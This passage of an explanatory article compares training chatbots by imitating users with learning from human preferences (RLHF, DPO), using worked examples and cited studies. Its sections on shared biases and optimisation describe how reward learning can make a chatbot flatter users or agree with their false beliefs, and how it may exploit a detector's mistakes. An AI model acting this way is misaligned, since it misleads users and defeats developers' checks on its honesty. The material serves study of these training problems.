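# Imitating satisfied users and learning from human preferences in dialogue

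## What a chatbot can learn from the person it talks to

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Present-day chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that developers have trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment. After this training, a model can continue almost any text, but nothing in the training favours continuations that help the person asking a question. Developers therefore train the model further, which requires people to show or tell them what a good reply looks like.

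A chatbot's conversations with its users are one source of training data, which developers can use in two ways. To imitate users, they train the chatbot to produce the message that the user wrote in the same context. They may use only conversations that seem to be going well. To learn from reward, they collect people's judgements of the chatbot's messages and train it to write messages that people judge more favourably. Those judgements can be explicit, as when a user presses a thumbs-down button, or implicit, as when a user irritably repeats a question.

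### One conversation and what each method takes from it

Suppose a traveller and a chatbot exchange six messages, three each. The traveller asks which currency Denmark uses, and the chatbot correctly replies, "The Danish krone." The traveller writes back, "Great, thanks. And Finland?" This time the chatbot gets it wrong: "Finland uses the krone too." The traveller, who has a guidebook open, answers, "No. You should have said that Finland uses the euro." The chatbot replies, "You are right, Finland uses the euro."

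Imitation training uses each user turn in this conversation as a target, meaning the text that the chatbot should learn to write, and everything before it as the context. The opening question has no context and teaches little. The next user turn, "Great, thanks. And Finland?", is a more useful target because it has the Denmark question and its answer as context. The last user turn is a complaint, with four messages of context. Complaints are poor examples to imitate, so developers can add a satisfaction filter, a classifier that estimates from the conversation whether the user is content, and train only on the turns that pass. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built their "self-feeding chatbot" around such a filter in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. Here the filter would keep the thank-you and drop the complaint.

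The surviving pair contains the fact about Denmark, but only in the context. Training on that pair makes the chatbot more likely to say thanks and ask a further question when somebody mentions the Danish krone, but does little to teach it to tell the next traveller what Denmark's currency is.

Reward learning attaches a judgement to each of the chatbot's messages in the same conversation. "The Danish krone" counts as a good reply to the Denmark question, and "Finland uses the krone too" counts as a bad reply to the Finland question. The developer can instead use preference comparisons, in which a person says which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The person would then see the wrong answer about Finland next to the right one and pick the right one. Reward learning uses the traveller's own sentences only to judge the chatbot's answers, never as text for the chatbot to produce.

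### Imitation as next-message prediction

Given the context, a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and imitation builds on this. The developer compares these probabilities with the token the human wrote, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable, and repeats this for each token in the message. This is called supervised fine-tuning, which is further training that raises the probability of given target texts. Older chatbots, including the self-feeding one, picked their replies from a stock of human-written lines instead of composing them, so training raised the score of the human's real message above the scores of other lines.

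This procedure doesn't check whether the target reply is worth copying. Weston (2016) states in *Dialog-based Language Learning* that an imitation example consists of a context and a reply that the developer assumes to be good. If that reply is bad, the model learns it just as readily.

### Reward models and RLHF

Learning from reward is more complex than imitation, because a model can't copy a judgement as it can copy a text. The standard solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot learns to write answers that a second model, trained on human judgements, scores highly. The historical example is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps.

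The first step is to collect demonstrations. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers a good assistant would give to about 13,000 prompts. The prompts came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers produced a first version of the assistant.

The second step was to train a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst, and the team collected these rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. The team then took a copy of the language model, replaced its last layer with one that output a single number instead of a next token, and trained it until the answer people had preferred tended to get the higher number.

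In the third step, optimisation, the assistant wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the assistant towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The reward model replaced the contractors, so no human looked at these answers. This makes the method affordable but also fragile, because a reward model is only accurate for answers resembling those it learned from. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the assistant drifted far from the version produced in the first step.

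Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most of these contractors had also supplied the preferences used to train InstructGPT, so the comparison slightly overstates the method's success. But a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

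RLHF itself begins with imitation, but in this first step the model imitates a paid writer playing the assistant, not a user. According to OpenAI, human trainers also wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of ChatGPT's first training conversations. Users didn't judge InstructGPT's answers either. They supplied prompts, and contractors guessed what they had wanted. Each training episode ended after one answer, before any user could reply. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread the users' intentions. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

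Developers can also do without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. The adjustment is largest where the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning. DPO resembles imitation in that it works from given texts, but every example also contains a text to avoid, and the human still only chooses between answers. The traveller would only have to pick "the euro" over "the krone", without writing anything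 about Finland.

### When the speakers have different jobs

Whether a user's messages are worth copying depends first on what the two speakers are there to do. A conversation is symmetric when both do the same job, so that either side's messages could serve as the other's. Small talk is the usual example, and another is LIGHT, an online game in which a human and a chatbot each play a character in a medieval fantasy world. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, split the game's dialogues into pairs of context and next message and kept only the pairs whose next message was written by a human. They assumed that an engaged player writes good lines even after the chatbot blunders. The assumption is reasonable in such a game, because a human playing a thief gives the chatbot a good example of how to answer a knight when it plays the thief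 itself.

In most uses of an assistant, a person asks and the chatbot answers. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* that copying the human then provides no supervision for the chatbot's answers, because the human never answers anything. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) add, in the technical report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, that people who treat the bot as an assistant do not want it to treat them the same way.

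ChatGPT users mostly ask for things, and the chatbot provides them. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers found that 49% of users' messages asked for information or advice, 40% requested a task, and 11% expressed a thought or feeling without expecting any action. Only the last group looks much like small talk. A chatbot that copied the other messages would respond to requests by making requests of its own.

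*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test. The team trained language models on the user turns of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, giving the model a one-line summary of what each user wanted. This produced a simulated user, as they intended, for testing assistants. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked for the answer. The larger of the two models stayed in the user's role, without supplying an answer, in 94% of 2,000 such cases. GPT-4o, an assistant that the team had only instructed to play a user, did so in 39%. Training on user turns also worked better when it started from a raw language model than from one that was already an assistant, which suggests that training for one role works against the other.

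User turns may still be useful to an assistant. A chatbot can keep the roles apart with labels, and it might learn something about language or people from predicting what users write, without ever taking the user's role. Hancock and colleagues left open whether predicting user turns could help as a side task. But a user's question is the wrong kind of text to use as a model of how to answer, and filtering for satisfaction doesn't change that, because satisfied users still ask questions.

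### Methods in between

The traveller did suggest a reply for the chatbot, in the sentence that began "You should have said". Several methods that lie between copying users and optimising a reward use corrections like this. The table applies five of them to the invented conversation.

| Method | What the model reads | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own highly rated answers | The Denmark question | Makes "The Danish krone" more likely, and discards the wrong answer about Finland |
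| Imitating users' corrections | Everything up to "And Finland?" | Makes the traveller's version, "Finland uses the euro", more likely |
| Predicting feedback | Everything up to and including the wrong answer | Makes the traveller's complaint more likely as a prediction of what comes next |
| Imitating its own revised answers | Everything up to "And Finland?" | Makes the chatbot's second attempt more likely as a first attempt |
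| Learning from hindsight | Everything up to "And Finland?" | Moves each word of the wrong answer towards what the model would have written with the complaint in view |

A chatbot can learn by imitating those of its own answers that people rated highly. Weston calls this reward-based imitation and discards every answer that earned no reward, which leaves a chatbot that is usually wrong with little to imitate. Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the chatbot writes several candidate answers, a reward model picks the best, and the chatbot trains on that one. This is close to RLHF, except that the chatbot learns nothing from the low-scoring candidates.

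A person can correct a chatbot by writing the reply it should have given. Xu and colleagues paid workers to chat with internet-connected bots and judge every reply. In the first round of training data, the workers accepted about 19,900 of 38,500 replies as good and wrote a better reply for about 6,600. For the rest, they corrected an earlier step in the bot's work, by supplying a better search query or marking the useful part of the search results. A written correction is probably the strongest signal a single exchange can give, but it takes effort, and the user has to know the answer.

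Predicting feedback is the least obvious of the five. Weston's learner answered questions about little stories ("Where is Mary?") and then had to predict its teacher's reply. To predict "No, the answer is kitchen", it has to work out that Mary is in the kitchen, using the same part of the network that produces its answers. In some conditions, the learner learned to answer correctly without any reward. The self-feeding chatbot used the same idea when it asked dissatisfied users what it should have said. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revives feedback prediction for modern language models and also presents a method for imitating revised answers. In that method, the model answers, receives a critique and tries again, and is then trained to give the second answer to the original prompt without seeing the critique. This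 training step was needed because ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts made the model better at using critiques but hardly improved its first try. The tests covered puzzles, mathematics and creative writing rather than chat logs.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that learns from chat logs without needing a rating or a second attempt. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. The method shows the same model the objection and recalculates how probable each token of its reply would have been. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that become less likely in hindsight, such as the surplus words, and raises the probability of those that become more likely. The user only complains, and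 the model infers the correction from the complaint, so misplaced complaints may influence training along with justified ones.

All these methods rely on the human as a speaker whose words are copied, as a judge who gives ratings, comparisons or complaints, or as both. Even a speaker in the right role can be a bad example. Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers may want a language model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to repeat it in half of its answers. Judging is often easier than speaking, since people can recognise many good answers that they could not have written, but judges can also be wrong. Without the guidebook, the traveller might well have thanked the chatbot for the false news that Finland uses the krone, and a system that learns from reward would have recorded a success. The evidence therefore has to show, for any given chatbot and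 its users, whether the human is a good speaker in the chatbot's role and a good judge of what the chatbot writes.

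## What each method assumes about the human, in theory

Every training method has an optimum, the behaviour it would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Calculating this optimum for imitation and for reward learning shows which human faults disappear with more data and which remain.

### What imitation reproduces

Let x stand for the context of a message and y for the message itself. Let q(y | x) be the share of users who write y in context x, and π(y | x) the probability that the chatbot writes it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm of π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. Imitation training minimises the average, over all user turns in the data, of

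loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the message. With unlimited data, the average loss in any one context has two parts:

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q) is the entropy of the users' messages. It measures how varied they are and doesn't depend on the chatbot. KL(q ‖ π) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over users' messages of log[q(y | x) / π(y | x)]. It measures how far the chatbot's distribution is from the users'. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the loss is lowest when π = q. For example, if 30% of users complain in some context, a perfect imitator complains there 30% of the time.

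With a finite number of examples, the match is only approximate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this limits the loss in quality. For any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of coherence or correctness, the imitator's average falls short of its teachers' by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, another measure of how much they differ. This distance shrinks as examples accumulate, provided that the model is flexible enough to represent the teachers. By the same reasoning, a good imitator can't score much better than its teachers either. The literature calls the teacher an "expert", but the theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy, good or bad. More data makes the chatbot more like its users, so whether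 it improves the chatbot depends on who those users are.

An imitator can still beat its average teacher if it always gives the most probable answer instead of sampling from its distribution. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and the rest give various wrong answers. The imitator will then be right every time. But if 60% of people make the same mistake, the imitator will always repeat it.

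### What a satisfaction filter changes

If a filter keeps message y in context x with probability a(x, y), the chatbot that best imitates the filtered data produces y with probability proportional to q(y | x) × a(x, y). The filter therefore removes bad examples only if it gives them a low chance of passing.

The filter in the self-feeding chatbot measured whether users were satisfied with the chatbot's replies, not whether their own messages were worth copying. Hancock and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the replies from 1 to 5, treated a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and ratings of 3 or more as satisfied, and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier also took the user's response as input, because a remark like "What are you talking about?" is clearer evidence of a bad reply than the reply itself. But it used the response only to assess the chatbot's last message. If the chatbot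 had done well, the user's response became a training target, even if it was dull, rude or false.

Suppose a chatbot collects 1,000 user turns. Of these, 300 are complaints, and 70 come from contented users but are unsuitable for the chatbot to copy. The filter keeps 90% of the contented turns and 10% of the complaints.

| Kind of user turn | Number before | Number kept | Share before | Share after |
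|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 300 | 30 | 30% | 4.5% |
| Contented but unsuitable | 70 | 63 | 7% | 9.5% |
| Contented and suitable | 630 | 567 | 63% | 86% |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 100% | 100% |

The filter removes most of the complaints. Unsuitable turns pass it as easily as suitable ones, so the share of unsuitable turns is higher in the filtered dataset. A filter that recognised satisfaction perfectly would raise that share further, to 10%.

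The problem is much larger for an assistant. If 600 of the 700 contented turns were requests, the same filter would raise the share of requests from 60% to 82%. Removing the requests would require a different classifier that judged whether each message would be a good thing for the chatbot to say.

### Comparisons and random mistakes

Reward learning needs a model of how human judgements arise. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a numerical reward r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

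p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 0.5 higher wins 62% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) over the comparisons, where "better" is the answer the person chose. With unlimited data, the learned difference in reward between answer A and the alternative converges to log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that people prefer A. Only differences in reward matter, since adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction.

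The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a single reward shared by all raters. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters, although they make it for most of their own analysis.

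Raters also make slips. Suppose each label is flipped with probability e, regardless of what the answers contain. A is then recorded as the winner either because people preferred it and no flip occurred, or because they preferred B and a flip did:

recorded preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is below one half, the recorded preference is above 50% exactly when p is, so the better answer still ranks higher. But the learned lead shrinks. With e = 0.2, a true preference of 90% is recorded as 74%, which reduces the lead from 2.2 to 1.0.

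Rating errors do limited harm if they narrow the better answer's lead without reversing it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimising a chatbot against a learned reward improves it as long as the reward puts all answers in the right order. The paper also shows that some one-sided errors act like random ones. For example, a rater's preference for whichever answer appears first causes no lasting distortion if the order is shuffled, because the resulting errors then go in both directions.

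Random flips do make learning slower. For a simplified family of models, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a bound on the error that is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. To keep the bound unchanged, a developer therefore needs 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. If the InstructGPT contractors, with their 73% agreement, all shared the same clear preferences and every disagreement came from random flips, each would have been wrong about 16% of the time, and the developers would have needed a little over twice as much data. Chowdhury and colleagues also give a corrected loss that cancels the flips on average:

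corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as recorded) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

The correction requires the flip rate, which developers rarely know, so in practice they would have to tune it on held-out data.

All these results assume that the probability of a flip doesn't depend on the content of the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops this assumption and lets the probability vary with the pair of answers. This is more realistic, since close calls and long answers are easier to misjudge, but it means a single flip rate can no longer describe the errors.

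### Shared biases

A bias that raters share doesn't average out. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user, and raters treat the flattery as worth an extra 0.5 of reward. They then prefer the flattering answer 62% of the time. A reward model trained on 100 comparisons might miss this tendency. With a million comparisons, the model predicts the raters' choices more accurately, but it does so by scoring the flattering answer about 0.5 higher, even though the two answers are equally good.

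In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens with answers that endorse a user's false belief. Such answers are a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a positive average means that the learned reward favours agreement.

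The average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative even when a majority of raters favours it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction. A few prompts on which nearly all raters care strongly about accuracy can produce this effect, but a few such raters can't produce it on their own.

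Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find a supportive answer kinder or hold the belief themselves. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, it would be a serious problem for learning from users, who almost always judge answers to their own questions. Balancing the topics wouldn't help, because the bias favours whatever each user believes, so users on opposite sides of a debate would both get agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes another possible source of bias, a shift in the raters' state while they work, which the reward model would learn in the same way.

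### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model and b the strength of the penalty, the objective for a given prompt is

objective = average of r(y) under π − b × KL(π ‖ π₀)

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = b log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + b log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

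objective = b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot. The second reaches its best value, zero, when π = π*. So the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/b) and rescales the results to sum to 1. When b is very large, the chatbot barely changes, and as b approaches zero, it gives only the answer with the highest reward.

DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues substituted b log[π(y) / π₀(y)] for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, where the unknown Z cancels because both answers share a prompt. The chatbot then trains directly on

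loss = −log σ(b log[π(better) / π₀(better)] − b log[π(worse) / π₀(worse)])

In the earlier example, the flattering answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the honest answer's. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the odds of the flattering answer after training are exp(0.5/b) to 1.

| Penalty b | Odds of the flattering answer | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
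| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

At b = 1, the chatbot flatters as often as the raters prefer flattery, 62% of the time. At b = 0.1, it flatters nearly always, so reward learning with a weak penalty turns a slight human tendency into a near-certainty. Imitation copies a tendency at the rate at which it occurs. If the same people had written the answers themselves and flattered in 62% of them, a chatbot that imitated them would also flatter 62% of the time, however long it trained.

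This also makes reward learning useful. If raters prefer a correct answer 62% of the time, the chatbot at b = 0.1 gives it over 99% of the time, which makes it far more reliable than the raters. Random flips reduce this only slightly. With e = 0.2, the recorded preference for the correct answer drops to 57%, and the chatbot still gives it 95% of the time. The chatbot would favor an answer just as strongly if raters preferred it 62% of the time because it flattered them.

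The result also depends on the starting model. If it flatters in 1% of its replies, the same reward at b = 0.1 raises that to 60%. If it flatters once in 10,000 replies, the result is 1.5%. In Shapira and colleagues' general formula, the change is proportional to the starting probability of the behaviour times the probability of its absence. A model that almost always sticks to the facts, whatever the user believes, is therefore hard to corrupt in this way. They also warn that the average reward predicts the direction of change only while optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make the model agree more often, even if corrections have a higher average reward.

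Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect. If the chatbot generates eight answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, it returns an honest answer only if all eight are honest, so it returns a flattering one 99.6% of the time. Here, the result would be the same even if flattering answers scored only 0.01 higher than honest ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers then made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less so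 on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the answers were generated with instructions to agree or to correct, the percentage may differ for answers that chatbots give without such instructions.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough that training doesn't increase agreement. In the example with two answers, the penalty would be 0.5. But the developer needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well.

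### When errors compound

Shared bias is a weakness of reward learning, but imitation has a different weakness that comes from copying one step at a time. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that an imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets next. If it learns from a driver who stays on the road, the data contain few examples of how to get back onto it. Once the learner drifts off, it is in a situation the driver never demonstrated and is more likely to make another mistake.

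Suppose a chatbot gives a bad reply 1% of the time in familiar contexts. If it recovers at once from each slip, it averages 0.2 mistakes in a conversation of 20 replies and 0.4 in one of 40. If it never recovers after the first slip, it averages about 2 mistakes in 20 replies and 7 in 40. Without recovery, doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes, which is why Ross and Bagnell's bound grows with the square of the length. They proposed training over several rounds in which control passes gradually from the teacher to the learner, so that the teacher also demonstrates what to do in situations the learner creates. They tested this on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

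Conversations with real users help with this to some extent, because the contexts contain the chatbot's own messages, including its mistakes. But the user writes the reply to each mistake, so imitating that reply teaches the chatbot how to respond to a partner's mistakes and little about how to recover from its own.

Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth can be avoided when training uses the logarithmic loss given above, which language models use. If the model can represent the teacher's behavior, and the quality of the whole sequence is measured on a fixed scale, the model doesn't need more demonstrations for longer sequences. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks didn't make the imitation worse. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. When each step adds its own reward, a teacher who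 behaves unpredictably, as people do in conversation, can still bring back the quadratic growth.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when the model cannot represent its teacher, the error of ordinary next-token training can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Using a different loss doesn't remove this growth if the loss is still a sum of separate losses for each token. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but they require an impractical amount of computation.

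In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of how the problem arises. One adjustable number controls the model's behaviour in both a common context and a very rare one. The best compromise is to get the common context right and give up on the rare one. But in the rare context, the log loss adds a penalty for every token of a long sequence, and the total outweighs the small per-token penalty for getting the common context wrong. Training therefore makes the model worse in the common context to fit the rare one. For a simplified class of models that write only zeros and ones, Jiang and colleagues found a practical method whose error grows with the square root of the length rather than the length itself. For a message of 400 tokens, this reduces the factor multiplying the error from about 400 to about 20, ignoring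 constants. They also proved that no efficient method that returns a model of the same class can do better in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, since they can represent far more than these simplified ones. But users know things that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as when their train leaves, and even a large model has no access to them. A chatbot that imitates "Mine goes at six" learns to state a departure time even though it isn't taking a train.

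RLHF avoids part of the mismatch because the chatbot trains on text it has written itself. But each of InstructGPT's training episodes was a single answer, so the training didn't cover recovering from a mistake in a later turn. Swamy and colleagues doubt that recovery explains much of RLHF's benefit even within an answer, because a language model can't normally delete a token it has written. The reward model is also less reliable on unfamiliar text.

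### Is judging easier than doing?

The best argument for using the human as a judge is probably that people can recognise good answers they couldn't write themselves. For example, a traveller who couldn't plan a rail journey through five cities can check whether a proposed plan makes every connection. Imitation limits the chatbot to what people can write, but reward learning lets it go beyond that, as far as people can still recognise a good answer.

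But it doesn't explain why developers should build a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it, when they could train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why the longer route often works better, even though the reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons and the answers the chatbot generates during training add no new human judgements. They proved that if the reward model and the chatbot can represent exactly the same reward functions, and optimisation is perfect, both routes lead to the same chatbot. The direct route is a form of maximum likelihood: it chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable. Imitation is also maximum likelihood, but the data here are mostly preference comparisons, so the theorem doesn't mean that copying users is as good as learning from their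 ratings.

In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for both routes. On the direct route, the model trained on the human comparisons. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO used the top and bottom summaries as a pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route consistently did better. It also improved a model that had already been through direct training, without any new human data.

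They then tested possible explanations for the gap. A second pass over the comparisons didn't close it, so more training wasn't the reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The gap also remained when all the summaries in the data came from a single model, so it didn't depend on the reward model having seen more varied text.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and a neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. The reward model first learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among chatbots that score well under that rule. Direct training has to learn the complicated behaviour straight from the data. Consistent with this, a much smaller reward model selected summaries about as well as one as large as the model that wrote them.

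If this is right, the advantage should disappear where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the longer route gained at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The longer route gained nothing there, although further direct training still helped slightly, so there was room to improve. The two-word test is weaker evidence, because a two-word summary may leave little to improve. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, and they expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data.

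These results suggest that reward learning suits conversations where judging a response is much easier than producing one, such as planning a journey, writing a program or summarising a document. Short factual answers are almost as easy to correct as to judge. A traveller who can tell that "the krone" is wrong for Finland probably knows that "the euro" is right, and might as well write the correction. The preference for simple rules may also cause problems. If "agree with the user" fits the ratings fairly well, a reward model may learn that rule before it learns the more complicated ones needed to judge whether an answer is right.

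### Two kinds of evidence about one goal

Imitation and reward learning look less like rivals if both are ways of finding out what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, develop this view for robots. They assume that a person has some hidden reward r in mind, and that everything the person does is a choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to

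exp(β × r(c))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. If an option isn't itself a piece of robot behaviour, as with a spoken instruction, the learner first has to translate it into the behaviour that it stands for.

In a comparison, the person chooses between two options that the learner can see, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the person chooses among everything they could have done. The learner can therefore learn more from a demonstration, but it has to guess which options the person was considering, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong conclusion about the reward. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most informative early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons more informative later. RLHF also uses demonstrations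 first and comparisons second.

The framework helps explain what goes wrong when an assistant copies its users. Imitating a user's question treats it as a demonstration, as though it were the best thing the chatbot could have said at that point, but the user was choosing among things for a customer to say. A complaint is closer to another case that Jeon and colleagues discuss, in which a person switches a robot off. The person could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence that its behaviour was worse than doing nothing. Likewise, a user who complains could have thanked the chatbot or moved on, so the complaint is evidence about the chatbot's last answer. Jeon and colleagues also cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. If chatbot users do the same, a thumbs-down means they expected a better answer,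 and the same answer might earn a thumbs-up from somebody who expected less.

Learning from users' follow-up messages has a similar justification. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model interprets their responses, their hindsight method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward without the user having to state it.

The formula also shows how the two methods differ. Imitation copies the person's β along with their goal, so the chatbot makes the right choice as unreliably as the person does. Reward learning is meant to infer the goal behind those unreliable choices, so that the chatbot can pursue it more consistently. But the formula treats every consistent tendency as part of the goal, so if people reliably favour flattery, the learned goal will include flattery. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that learning with a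 wrong model of the human can leave the robot with a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. This is probably true of random slips in writing and rating, but not of errors that come from mistaken beliefs. A traveller who believes that Finland uses the krone would give that answer if asked, and would also prefer it to the right answer in a comparison. A learner that treated these as independent evidence would count one mistaken belief twice and become more confident in it.

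## Experiments on imitating satisfied users

In 2019, Hancock and colleagues used the self-feeding chatbot to test imitation of satisfied users. They chose small talk, which favours imitation because both speakers play the same role.

### How the chatbot fed itself

The team trained a first version of the chatbot on 20,000 examples from PersonaChat, a public dataset of short conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) try to get to know each other. Other crowdworkers then chatted with this version and rated its replies, which produced 1,000 labelled examples for the satisfaction classifier. To separate dissatisfied ratings (1 out of 5) clearly from satisfied ones (3 to 5), the team dropped the 2s, so the classifier had no examples of mildly disappointing replies to learn from.

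In a simulated deployment, crowdworkers then talked to the chatbot as they would to somebody they had just met, and no longer gave ratings. After each user message, the classifier estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the message became a new example to imitate, and the conversation continued. Otherwise, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. It stored the answer, thanked the user and asked for a new topic. The chatbot is meant to be retrained at intervals on everything it has collected.

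The team used all the stored answers, unedited, for a second training task. The network read the conversation up to the bad reply and predicted the user's advice. The same network chose the chatbot's replies, so anything it learned about advice could improve those too. A special marker separated advice from ordinary conversation. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were lines the chatbot could have used verbatim, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The rest were suggestions beginning with words like "you could have said", instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", or lists of options.

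The filter missed some complaints. In one published conversation, a user asks how old the chatbot's children are, and it answers with a remark about air conditioning. The user objects: "that has nothing to do with what i said." The classifier missed this, so the loop's rule made the complaint an example for the chatbot to imitate, and the chatbot went on to talk about straightening its hair.

### Detecting dissatisfaction

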